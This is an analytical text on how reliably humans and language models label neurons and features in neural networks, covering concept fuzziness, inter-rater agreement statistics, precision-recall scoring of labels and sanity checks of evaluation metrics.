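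Some of the disagreement between people is also quite consistent. Hampton and Passanisi (2015), in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, argue that if people agree with themselves more than with others, they must have somewhat different personal versions of the same concept. They cite an analysis in which one group accepted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40%, while another group did the reverse. Adding more judges would make the average more reliable here, but that average might not match any one person's concept of sport.

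Hampton and Passanisi also tested whether people who agree about examples agree about definitions. Students at a Sicilian university rated how typical examples were of categories such as insects, tools and sports, and how important features were to each category. When they repeated both tasks a week later, each person's pattern of ratings was fairly stable. But across five samples, two people who rated the examples similarly were no more likely to rate the features similarly. If labellers are like these students, two of them could write the same phrase for a neuron but apply it to different inputs, or sort the inputs the same way but describe them differently.

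The evidence closest to labelling comes from machine learning. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term *concept evolution* for changes in a person's idea of a category while they are labelling data for it. In one of its experiments, nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that they gave the same answer 81.7% of the time on average, so a typical expert changed about 37 labels.

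Six of the nine experts showed a significant imbalance on a test of symmetry, which compares the number of changes in each direction. Occasional slips would be expected to move about as many pages into the category as out of it, so a lopsided result suggests that the expert's boundary for the category had moved. These experts label data professionally and were given the category in advance, but people who label neurons are usually not given one.

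Kulesza and colleagues also tested a remedy, a tool that let people sort difficult items into named groups within "yes" and "no". A person deciding which pages are about cats could put lions in one group and cat posters in another, and later move either group as a whole. People who used the tool revised their labels more often, and their labels were more consistent, so revising a label isn't in itself a sign of unreliability. Cammarata's change of mind about the neuron for cats and cars came with new images and a stated reason, unlike drift, in which the standard changes without anyone deciding to change it.

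### Ten neurons and two cut-offs

A small example shows how much these troubles can affect a published figure. Suppose a judge rates ten neurons for how well a single concept covers the inputs that activate each of them:

0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2

If 0.6 is enough to call a neuron interpretable, eight of the ten are, but only four are if the cut-off is 0.8. One researcher could report that 80% of the neurons are interpretable and another that 40% are, from the same network and ratings.

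Suppose a second, stricter judge rates every neuron 0.1 lower. Six neurons then pass the cut-off of 0.6 and two pass the cut-off of 0.8. The two judges put the neurons in the same order and their ratings correlate perfectly, but at the higher cut-off the second judge finds half as many interpretable neurons as the first. A neuron's rating also depends on how broad a concept the judge tries. The neuron with 0.4 may have got that rating for "taxi", and a judge who tried "car" might have given it 0.9.

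However, only some of the verdicts are unstable. If each of the first judge's ratings could be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction, at most one verdict would change at the cut-off of 0.6, and at most two at 0.8. The neuron rated 0.95 passes in every version of the example so far, and the one rated 0.2 always fails. No rating falls between 0.4 and 0.6, so the same eight neurons pass at any cut-off above 0.4 and up to 0.6. Readers can see this only if they have all ten ratings, not just the "80%".

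### The argument

The case against human judgement can now be put in four steps:

1. To call a component interpretable is to match it to a human concept.
2. Human concepts are fuzzy and unstable.
3. So whether a component counts as interpretable depends on the judge and the threshold.
4. A verdict that depends on the judge and the threshold cannot establish a fact about the network.

If all four are right, the percentage of neurons rated interpretable reflects the people who rated them, and someone could rate every component in a model without understanding any better how the model works.

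### Jobs without names

The opening step describes most labelling accurately, but a component can have a definite job that a search for a shared property would never reveal. For example, a program might repeat an operation five times and count the repetitions. The counter has an exact job, yet it corresponds to nothing in the text the program reads or the answer it prints. Someone who looked only at the inputs for which the counter was high might see no pattern in them. To understand the counter, they would have to understand the procedure that uses it. If a network contains components like this, labellers will tend to call them uninterpretable because they looked for a shared property in the inputs and did not study the procedure.

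A network may also rely on visible properties of the input that people don't use. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. A network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes could rely on a texture typical of sweaters. This would work well on most photographs, although people recognise sweaters by other means. Freiesleben warns that people interpreting ambiguous images tend to find the concepts they already have, and would probably overlook a texture like this one.

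The set of human concepts isn't fixed, though. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, and notes that nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago. By this standard, researchers can invent a concept to suit a component and define it as precisely as they need to, so a component can match a human concept without matching a vague everyday word. The 2020 study of curve detectors did something similar when it defined opposing curves by an exact angle.

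This freedom weakens the argument from fuzziness, but it also lets someone invent a concept to fit any set of inputs. A match between a concept and part of a network therefore means little unless it meets some further condition. Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Examples that activate the part are evidence for the first condition but not the second.

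### How fuzzy are the labels?

The psychological experiments support the claim that human concepts are fuzzy and unstable, but they don't show that every label is. The students who took part mostly judged words in a list, and had most of their trouble with borderline items. A neuron's label can be far more precise than "furniture". Applying the label "Arabic script" takes almost no judgement, while "errors in code" takes more. However, labellers may be less consistent than the students were, since they have to think of the category as well as apply it.

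*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) criticises enumerative safety, a plan in which researchers would list all the features in a model and check whether any of them is dangerous. Segerie objects that the field's central notion, the feature, "seems to be intrinsically fuzzy and is still not defined", so nobody can know when such a list is complete. He also doubts that researchers could judge the features one by one. If a channel in a vision model seems to respond to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a dangerous object.

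One reader of the essay replied that "gene" and "species" are fuzzy concepts too, but that biologists have learned a great deal with them. On this view, a fuzzy concept guides early research, and the results show where it needs to be replaced. The history of genetics fits this view well. Geneticists worked out the order of genes along chromosomes decades before anyone knew that genes are made of DNA.

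But geneticists could do so because breeding experiments let them test their claims. The example shows that a science can make progress with a poorly defined central concept, but it gives no reason to think that "feature" will turn out to be as useful as "gene". It is also a weaker defence of enumerative safety than of interpretability in general, because checking every feature requires knowing what counts as one, whereas a biologist can study finches without settling what a species is.

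### A very low threshold

The dependence on a threshold isn't confined to invented examples. Freiesleben discusses *network dissection*, a method from 2017 for matching units in image classifiers to concepts. People first mark the region of each picture that shows a given concept, such as a wheel. Researchers then compare this region with the region where a unit is most active, and divide the area that the two have in common by the total area that they cover together:

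IoU = area of overlap / area of union

The result, called intersection over union, is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The researchers counted a unit as matching a concept if the score was above 0.04.

Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low and complains that the researchers didn't explain it. Two regions of equal size with a score of 0.04 share only about 8% of their area. Even the best examples the researchers displayed scored no more than 0.30. At that score, regions of equal size share about 46% of their area, which is better than 0.30 sounds but still far from a close match.

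Even with a low threshold for a match, only a small fraction of the units passed in ResNet, which the researchers considered the most interpretable of their networks. About three-quarters of the concepts matched no unit, while "airplane" matched 37. Freiesleben doubts that single units represent human concepts, partly because of these figures and partly because of what happened when researchers removed units. A network's performance on the relevant class of picture fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This doesn't follow, because if the units duplicate one another, the network could cope easily with losing one but badly with losing all of them.

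Freiesleben's doubts concern where concepts are stored more than whether people can judge them. If he is right, researchers should hesitate to name single units after human concepts, but a person could still accurately label a combination of units, such as a feature from a sparse autoencoder. His evidence comes from image classifiers, and later results from Tigges and colleagues on a language model are more favourable to single neurons.

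The third step of the argument therefore holds for counts and for individual components close to the cut-off. It is much less convincing for a component that passes at any reasonable cut-off with any attentive judge. Network dissection also found that rotating the units, which replaces each one with a mixture of several, made them match human concepts less well. Even if a cut-off of 0.04 is far too lenient, that does not explain why the original units did better than the mixtures under the same rule.

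### From a verdict to a fact

The last step is the weakest. The earlier steps show at most that a verdict depends partly on the judge and the threshold, but it would have to depend only on them to establish nothing about the network. Whether a man of 1.85 metres counts as tall, for example, depends on the judge and the threshold, but his height does not, and anyone who calls him tall has said something true about him, if a little vague.

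The comparison with height makes interpretability look better than it is, because height can be checked with a tape measure. In the example of the ten neurons, the 0.85 came from the same judge whose standards were in doubt. If researchers published all ten ratings and the cut-off, readers could choose their own cut-off, and the threshold would no longer be a serious objection. But readers would still have only one person's opinion of how well the concept fits, so the label also has to pass a test that doesn't depend on the judgement that produced it.

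Sometimes researchers can remove the fuzzy concept from the test. Two people may disagree about how far a line must bend to be a curve. But if an experimenter draws a series of lines, each a little more bent than the last, and measures the neuron's activation on each, nobody has to decide which lines are curves. The result is a range of curvature over which activation rises. The experimenter used the concept of a curve to decide what to draw, but the result doesn't depend on it, much as with the scaffolding in the reply about genes.

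Abstract concepts such as reputation and deceit are harder, because they can't be measured as curvature can. Someone has to read the passages and decide whether each contains the concept, but that person needn't be the labeller or know how the component responded. A blind judge can be fairly unreliable and still provide good evidence, because random errors make a good label look worse without making a useless one look good. Suppose half the passages in a test contain the concept and the judge gets 18% of them wrong at random, about the rate at which the machine learning experts contradicted themselves. A perfect detector will then agree with the judge on 82% of the passages. A component that has nothing to do with the concept, and is active on a random half of the passages, will agree on about 50%, just as it would with a perfect judge.

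A more consistent judge would not remove errors that the judge and the network share. If every passage about reputation in the test is also about politicians, a component for politicians will match the blind judge's judgements nearly all the time. This is a failure of validity and has little to do with fuzziness. The label "questions about songs" for the BERT neuron had the same fault, although most people can easily recognise a question about a song. Changing the texts would expose the mistake, and an intervention on the component might too, if researchers had written down beforehand what the label implies for the output.

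Sometimes the same person finds the pattern, chooses the phrase and decides whether each new example fits, all while seeing the activations. The argument against human judgement does succeed here, because that person can widen the concept a little after each awkward example until the label fits all of them, whatever the component does. Publishing the ratings and the threshold wouldn't help much.

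## Whether judges agree with each other and with themselves

The simplest way to guard against a labeller who stretches a concept to fit is to have a second person judge the same components separately. Suppose two people give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 neurons and disagree about 30 of them. In each disagreement exactly one of them is wrong, so they made at least 30 mistakes between them, or 15 each on average. They could also both be wrong about any of the 70 neurons they agree on.

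*Reliability* is how consistently repeated judgements give the same result, whether they come from different people or from one person on different days. *Validity* is how well a judgement captures what it is supposed to capture. For a label, that is something true about the network. Validity requires some reliability, because judges who often contradict each other can't all be right. Reliable judgements can still be invalid, though, because people can agree on something false.

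### Agreement by chance

Percentage agreement overstates how well two judges agree when both give one answer almost every time. Suppose each judge calls 95 of 100 neurons interpretable, with no overlap between the five that each rejects. They agree on 90 neurons, slightly fewer than the 90.5 they would agree on, on average, if each had assigned 95 yeses and 5 noes at random (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905).

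*Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each judge had accepted 50 neurons and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.8.

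The judges may have been careful even though kappa was negative. Perhaps nearly all of the neurons were easy to interpret and each judge made a few slips. But these 100 neurons provide no evidence that the judges can tell an interpretable neuron from an uninterpretable one. Testing that would require a sample with more doubtful neurons, because kappa depends on the sample as well as on the judges.

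The choice of statistic matters in published comparisons too. *C²R* (2026) reports that three people each predicted activations for 450 examples, and that their answers matched a language model's 97.3% of the time. Scores derived from the people's answers had a correlation of 0.74 with scores derived from the model's. These figures measure different things, but a reader who saw only the 97.3% would think the model was a nearly perfect substitute for a person.

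### Judging a label that already exists

Some recent agreement figures are high even after the correction. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what activates a feature, what outputs the feature makes more likely, and how the two are connected. A feature might respond to words about cats and make "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Two interpretability researchers each rated the agent's descriptions of 40 features for plausibility on a five-point scale, without seeing the automatic scores or each other's ratings.

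Their weighted kappa was 0.841. This measure penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. When a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a pass, they agreed on 37 of the 40 features, with an unweighted kappa of 0.826.

The sample raised the kappa because it was chosen to include features with low, middling and high automatic scores, whereas 200 of the 250 features in the main experiment had passed all the automatic tests. If both researchers had passed 90% of the features, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance, and the same 37 matches would have given a kappa of only about 0.58.

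The researchers agreed less when classifying the connection between a feature's inputs and its outputs. The options were equivalence (the same concept), shift (different but related concepts) and break (no coherent connection). They chose the same label for 28 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.576.

Those two numbers imply that the researchers would agree by chance only 29% of the time. Judges who use three labels in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so the researchers must have used the labels in different proportions. The figures are possible only if at least 11 of the 12 disagreements were of one kind, with the same researcher choosing one particular label and the other choosing another. It looks more like the researchers defined the labels differently than like they were careless, and a clearer rule for borderline cases might remove most of the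 disagreements.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, found a similar pattern among three experts who examined features of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. The experts sorted the features into five categories, including features that machine-written labels explained well and "noisy" features with no coherent pattern. Kappa ranged from 0.481 to 0.663, and the experts differed mainly in how strictly they chose between these two categories. Only 33 features received hand labels from more than one expert, a small sample for comparing them.

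A program then extended each expert's labels to all 16,384 features, and small differences between the experts grew. For example, one category was for features whose machine-written labels had missed a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix. The experts put three, six and four features in it by hand, and the program increased those totals to 70, 1,187 and 820.

The experts also worked in different ways. Two of them studied the examples and formed their own idea before reading the phrases that the machine-written labels had in common, while the third read the phrases first. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The third expert searched the examples for it, found few matches and decided that the label needed revision. Within three hours, the expert noticed wordings such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label, which may well have been the better verdict. This expert reversed two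 other verdicts in the same way. Kim and colleagues blame anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first idea one is given, and recommend looking at the evidence first.

Crowdworkers can contradict themselves within a single task. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) showed workers ten images that strongly activated a neuron and asked them to rate four descriptions and then pick the best. In about 27% of 3,000 responses, the worker picked a description they had rated lower than another. The researchers discarded these responses. Workers earned eight cents a response, so inattention is a more likely explanation than an unstable concept, but a researcher who asked only one of the two questions would not have noticed the contradiction.

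The machine learning experts in the study by Kulesza and colleagues returned to the same web pages weeks later, but neither the experts nor the crowdworkers who labelled network components did the same with those components. So there is better evidence about whether people who label networks agree with each other than about whether they agree with themselves over time.

### Writing a label from scratch

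It is easier to accept a plausible phrase than to independently come up with the same phrase as someone else. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) gave five people pictures of birds from twelve species, with coloured regions showing which parts had mattered to an image classifier. The participants grouped the regions and named the groups however they liked, and could leave any region out.

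The five people largely agreed about which regions they could name. The most common outcome was that all five named a region, and the next most common was that none did. To compare two people's groups, the researchers paired one person's groups with the other's to maximize the overlap. On average, 78% of the regions that both people had named fell into paired groups. This rose to 91% when one person's group could be matched with several of the other's smaller groups.

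Judges agreed less on the names, giving only 57% of the matched regions names with the same meaning, such as "beak" and "nose". The share was about 98% if one name could cover part of the other, as with "open wing" and "wing". Most of the disagreement was therefore about the level of detail, though this rule was generous enough to count "wing" as compatible with "wing and eye". Birds also have a limited number of parts to name. People describing features of a language model have far more phrases to choose from and would probably agree less often.

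The 57% and the 92.5% of pass verdicts on which Liu's two researchers agreed come from different networks, people and tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much writing a label from scratch lowers agreement. The two results are still consistent, because a person may find several phrases plausible for one component, and two judges can then both accept a label that neither would have written.

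An earlier study shows how selecting components can make agreement look better. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed raters fifteen images for each unit of a scene-classification network, with the most active patches highlighted. The raters said whether a phrase someone had written earlier described most of the patches. Units whose phrases they accepted counted as interpretable, and a second group of raters then judged the phrases for those units. Raters also judged the labels the automatic method had assigned to these units.

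| Layer | Units that counted as interpretable | Human phrases that the second group accepted | Automatic labels that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues suggest that people agree more readily about the objects and parts that units detect in the last layer than about the shapes and textures in earlier ones. That is plausible, but in the percentages for human phrases, the second group judged only phrases that the first had accepted. The figures therefore don't show how often the two groups would have agreed to reject a phrase. Kappa doesn't help, because the first group's verdict was always yes for these units.

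### One description for every neuron

Differences between people's descriptions become a serious problem when researchers treat the descriptions as correct answers. MILANNOTATIONS contains three people's descriptions of each of its neurons, which come from image networks. Bai and colleagues used it to compare three automatic labelling methods, including their own, on 103 neurons. They chose neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar, and used three standard measures of text similarity.

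They then gave every neuron the same description, "depictions". Over all the layers together, it beat every real method on all three measures:

| Measure of similarity | Best real method | "Depictions" | Between the human descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| MPNet | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.122 |
| BERTScore | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |

In the last of the four layers, Bai and colleagues' method scored slightly better than "depictions" on two of the measures. But on MPNet and BERTScore, "depictions" was closer to people's descriptions than those descriptions were to each other.

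Bai and colleagues conclude that the collection is too noisy to serve as an answer key. The similarity measures may be partly responsible, since a vague word can be moderately similar to almost any phrase about a picture. Either way, the comparison had the same weakness as the 90% agreement between judges who accept nearly everything. A description that is the same for every neuron contains no information about any particular one, so its score is a natural baseline, and a score below that doesn't show that a method can tell neurons apart.

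### Tests that avoid names

If people see the same pattern but describe it differently, a researcher can test whether they recognise it without asking them to describe it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) does this with an odd-one-out test. The evaluator reads five passages, four of which activate a feature, and has to find the fifth, called the intruder, which activates other features instead. The evaluator was a language model, but the idea comes from a 2009 test of whether people could pick out a word that didn't belong.

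A feature's score is the share of intruders that the evaluator finds. The researchers calculated it separately for ten bands of activation, from weak to strong, and then took the average. The separate figures show whether a pattern that is obvious at strong activations persists at weaker ones. Guessing is right 20% of the time, and the correction for this has the same form as kappa. An accuracy of 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

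*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a version with pictures. Participants see nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it least. They choose which new image belongs with the first nine, and the neuron's score is the share of participants who choose correctly. The paper defends this as a practical way to handle fuzzy concepts, since researchers can measure whether people sort new cases correctly even if nobody can define the category.

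*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) used this method, with two new images to choose from, to compare neurons with features. The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed 15,720 answers from the 393 who passed the practice and attention checks. For each of 80 neurons in an image classifier, they took the 300 images that activated it most, split the whole layer's activations on those images into several directions, and used the direction that was most often the strongest as the feature. Participants did better with these features than with the neurons in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

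Participants may sometimes have used a shortcut to find the right answer. In one trial, the weakly activating images showed monkeys, and it was easier to tell that the answer was unrelated to monkeys than to spot the visual pattern. For the second experiment, the researchers therefore tried to choose weakly activating images from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. Scores for neurons in the deepest layers fell sharply, but the overall difference between the experiments was not statistically significant. The researchers thought this change only partly removed the shortcut. They call the score a "loose proxy of interpretability" because people can group images correctly without understanding what unites them.

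*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) includes a task that may be harder to do well by relying on the general subject of a picture. Participants see example images with the active areas marked, then click where they expect the feature to be in a new image. They describe the feature only in a separate task. Clicking requires some idea of where the pattern is, but a participant who always clicks on the main object could still do quite well.

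These tests avoid names but still depend on human judgement, because a researcher decides which examples to show and how closely the wrong answers resemble them. Scores also depend on similarity that people can see, so they may be low for polysemantic neurons and for components that have a precise function but no visible pattern in their inputs.

A high score can also be misleading. One expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that seemed to respond to every word beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", which activated another feature. People would probably pass an odd-one-out test on "sta" words easily, but they would have no reason to suspect the exception, because "state" would never appear among the examples that activate the feature.

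### Shared mistakes

Several judges can overlook the same thing. In 2024, machine learning researchers interested in AI safety described components of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and rated how interpretable each one was from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features 52.8. The organisers noticed that the raters often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and ignored grammar, such as "plural nouns". Two years later, one of the experts in the study by Kim and colleagues similarly said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

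A simple model shows why agreement can't reveal such a habit. Suppose each judge's ratings reflect the truth, a bias that all the judges share, and some random error of the judge's own, and that these three are unrelated. If a judge's ratings have a correlation of v with the truth and b with the shared bias, then the correlation between two judges is

r = v² + b²

The ratings from Liu's two researchers correlated at 0.865, but that agreement is compatible with different levels of accuracy. If the researchers shared no bias, each one's ratings would correlate at 0.93 with the truth. If half of the 0.865 came from a shared bias, the figure would be only 0.66.

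Extra judges average out the random error but not the bias. When v and b are equal, the average of any number of judges has a correlation of at most 0.71 with the truth. Adding a language model as a judge may not help either. The automatic scores in the same study had correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with the two researchers' ratings, but a model trained on human writing may also be biased towards topics over grammar. Kim and colleagues gave the same warning about consensus among machine-written labels.

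The examples can also mislead every judge in the same way. Ten people who saw only the Quora sentences for the BERT neuron would probably all have labelled it "questions about songs".

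## Whether a label predicts when the component is active

Those ten people could discover their mistake by trying the label on other texts. If the neuron responded to questions about songs, such questions would activate it in any collection, and most other sentences wouldn't. Every label implies a prediction like this about inputs its author never saw. Researchers can check the prediction against the component's activations, which are numbers and need no human judgement.

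### Precision and recall

The *precision* of a label is the share of inputs fitting the label that also activate the component. Its *recall* is the share of inputs activating the component that also fit the label. Here the label is the detector and the inputs that activate the component are the target. The two measures were swapped for the curve neuron, where the neuron was the detector and curves were the target.

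Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 of a million excerpts. Its label fits 500 excerpts, and the neuron is active on 450 of them. The label's precision is 450/500, or 0.90, and its recall is 450/1,000, or 0.45. More than half of the excerpts that activate the neuron don't fit the label, but the twenty that activate it most strongly may all fit, so someone who saw only those twenty would have no reason to doubt the label.

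A label can also be too broad. If another label for this neuron fits 5,000 excerpts, including 950 of the 1,000 where the neuron is active, its recall is 0.95 but its precision is only 0.19. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and reports that an automatic method still gave a high score to a label covering every use of "stop". EleutherAI, a research group that released scoring tools in July 2024, uses a similar feature to illustrate a label that is too narrow. The feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", so a label that mentions only "don't" has high precision but low recall.

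### Four ways to score a label

In *detection*, an evaluator reads the label and some excerpts, and picks out the excerpts that should activate the component. The evaluator can be a person but is usually a language model. EleutherAI uses excerpts that activate the component at all strengths, from weak to strong, and adds random excerpts on which it is inactive. *Fuzzing* is similar, but some words in each excerpt are marked, and the evaluator decides whether the marked words fit the label.

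In *simulation*, the evaluator predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This takes much more computation than detection or fuzzing. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with the same language model would cost $4,700 by simulation and $125 by either of the other methods.

*Generation* reverses the task. The evaluator writes new texts that fit the label, and the score depends on how many of them activate the component. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that failed. One described a feature as responding to instructions for web development, but texts written to fit it produced no activation. Texts written to fit a narrower label, about the programming language Dart and some of its software packages, activated the feature strongly. The other label was "third-person singular verbs", for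 a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Generation exposes labels that are too broad but tends to miss those that are too narrow, because the evaluator writes only what the label describes. Detection tends to miss labels that are too broad. In the example of the million excerpts, the broad label fits 4,050 of the 999,000 excerpts on which the neuron is inactive, or about 0.4%. If a test includes twenty of these inactive excerpts, chosen at random, there is a 92% chance that the label fits none of them and the test fails to reveal its low precision.

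EleutherAI summarises detection by *balanced accuracy*, which averages the shares of activating and inactive excerpts that the evaluator classifies correctly. An evaluator who applied each label perfectly would score about 0.97 with the broad label and 0.72 with the narrow one. Choosing by this score would therefore favour the broad label, even though the component is inactive on about four-fifths of the excerpts that label fits.

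One remedy is to choose inactive sentences that resemble the activating ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that these were better at showing a label to be wrong. For the "stop" feature, a sentence such as "the bus will stop here" would be much more informative than a random sentence about tax.

### Grades instead of yes or no

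For a label like "deceit", many excerpts fit only partly. If several people judge each excerpt, the share who say it fits can serve as its grade. Suppose six excerpts have grades of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the component is active on the first four. If excerpts graded at least 0.5 count as fitting, the label predicts activity with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 changes precision to 0.8 and recall to 1.

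Researchers can avoid the cut-off by adding up the grades themselves. If c(x) is the grade of excerpt x, and a(x) is 1 when the component is active and 0 when it isn't, then

precision = Σ c(x)·a(x) / Σ c(x)

recall = Σ c(x)·a(x) / Σ a(x)

This gives a precision of 2.8/3.2, or 0.875, and a recall of 2.8/4, or 0.70. The recall is low partly because the formula treats weak and strong activations alike, so even a weak response to a borderline excerpt lowers the component's score.

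A correlation also depends on how strong each activation is. If the six activations are 9, 8, 5, 3, 0 and 0, their correlation with the grades is about 0.93. A feature that responds strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly to similar bridges could therefore score well if the judges gave those bridges low but positive grades. With yes-or-no judgements, somebody would have to count the weak responses as either correct or mistaken.

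Researchers can also use grades to design a test. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues used a scale from 0, for text unrelated to the label, to 3, for text that the label describes exactly. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) wrote sentences for each grade to test a Llama 3.1 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". A sentence about quantum fluctuations got 0, one about chatting in bistros got 1, one about a macchiato got 2, and one about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse got 3. Activation rose with each grade. But a macchiato is a coffee, so another judge might well have given that sentence a 3.

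### Which scores notice a bad label

With so many scores in use, researchers need to know whether a score would fall if the label got worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They first showed that seemingly different methods can all be written as a comparison of two lists. One list contains the component's activation on each input, and the other contains a number for how well each input fits the label, which may come from crowdworkers, a labelled data set or a language model. They put the methods of 19 earlier studies into this form and compared 18 scores.

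When researchers ask people only whether a phrase fits the strongest examples, as in the 2024 crowdworker ratings, they measure only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a neuron that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, although "animal" also fits the pictures on which the neuron is inactive. "Dog" has perfect precision but leaves out the cat. Intersection over union, which network dissection used to measure overlap between areas of a picture, also works for sets of inputs, and only "pet" gets a perfect score on it.

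For the sanity checks, they took components whose correct concept was known and corrupted the record of which inputs contained it. In the missing labels test, they randomly changed about half of the yeses to noes, as if the label had become too specific. In the extra labels test, they changed enough random noes to yeses to roughly double the number of yeses, as if the label had become too general. A sound score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of components, both in real networks and in idealised cases. For some of the scores, the table gives the share of components in real networks for which the score fell. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R).

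| Score | Half the yeses removed | Yeses doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Only five of the 18 scores passed: cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the last three in the table. Most failures occurred because components are rarely active. Suppose a concept is present in one input in 10,000 and a label matches it perfectly. If the label is then extended to cover twice as many inputs, it is wrong about one input in 10,000, so its accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9999, while its precision falls from 1 to 0.5. For concepts present in more than a tenth of inputs, every score except recall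 passed the extra labels test in the idealised cases.

The same correlation can pass or fail depending on the choice of inputs. Many studies save money by computing it on a mixture of the inputs that activate the component most strongly and a random sample. Few of these inputs fit the label without activating the component, so the score barely changes when the label becomes too broad.

A score should at least pass these checks. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of a classifier. Correlation on all inputs did best, with 0.88 on a scale where guessing gets about 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Precision got 0.80, almost as much as F1, despite failing one of the checks. This may be because few of the wrong labels in that experiment were narrower versions of the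 right one.

A score can also be repeatable but insensitive to such errors. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much four scores changed with the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the label. Detection was the most stable overall. But they calculated it as the chance that an activating excerpt ranks above a random inactive one, and that kind of score failed the extra labels test. Fuzzing was unreliable even when they only paraphrased the label.

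They also found that average scores could be repeatable even when the scores of individual features were not. Average detection scores for one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten features that scored highest on one random draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. For simulation scores in the same model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%.

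A scorer can even do well without reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. On 500 features, language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that only counted the marked words reached 0.969, because wrongly marked excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and correctly marked ones had 1.9. This rule was given the number of marks on the wrong excerpts, but a rule without that information still reached 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

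Chen found no sign that the language models had counted the marks, and did not show that published rankings are wrong. But the results mean that a score of 0.84 on such a test is weak evidence for a label until researchers compare it with the score of a rule that ignores the label. Shuffling the labels is another useful control. When Chen removed the clues by cutting the excerpts at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331. With shuffled labels the correlation fell to 0.013, so the real labels carried information.

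### Coffee, coffins and Cyrillic

Some wrong labels would do well on nearly all of these tests. Ronge and colleagues found a second coffee feature, in a later layer, with the label "references to coffee". It was active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", apparently because both contain "coff". A feature for "Morocco" was also active on other words containing "mor".

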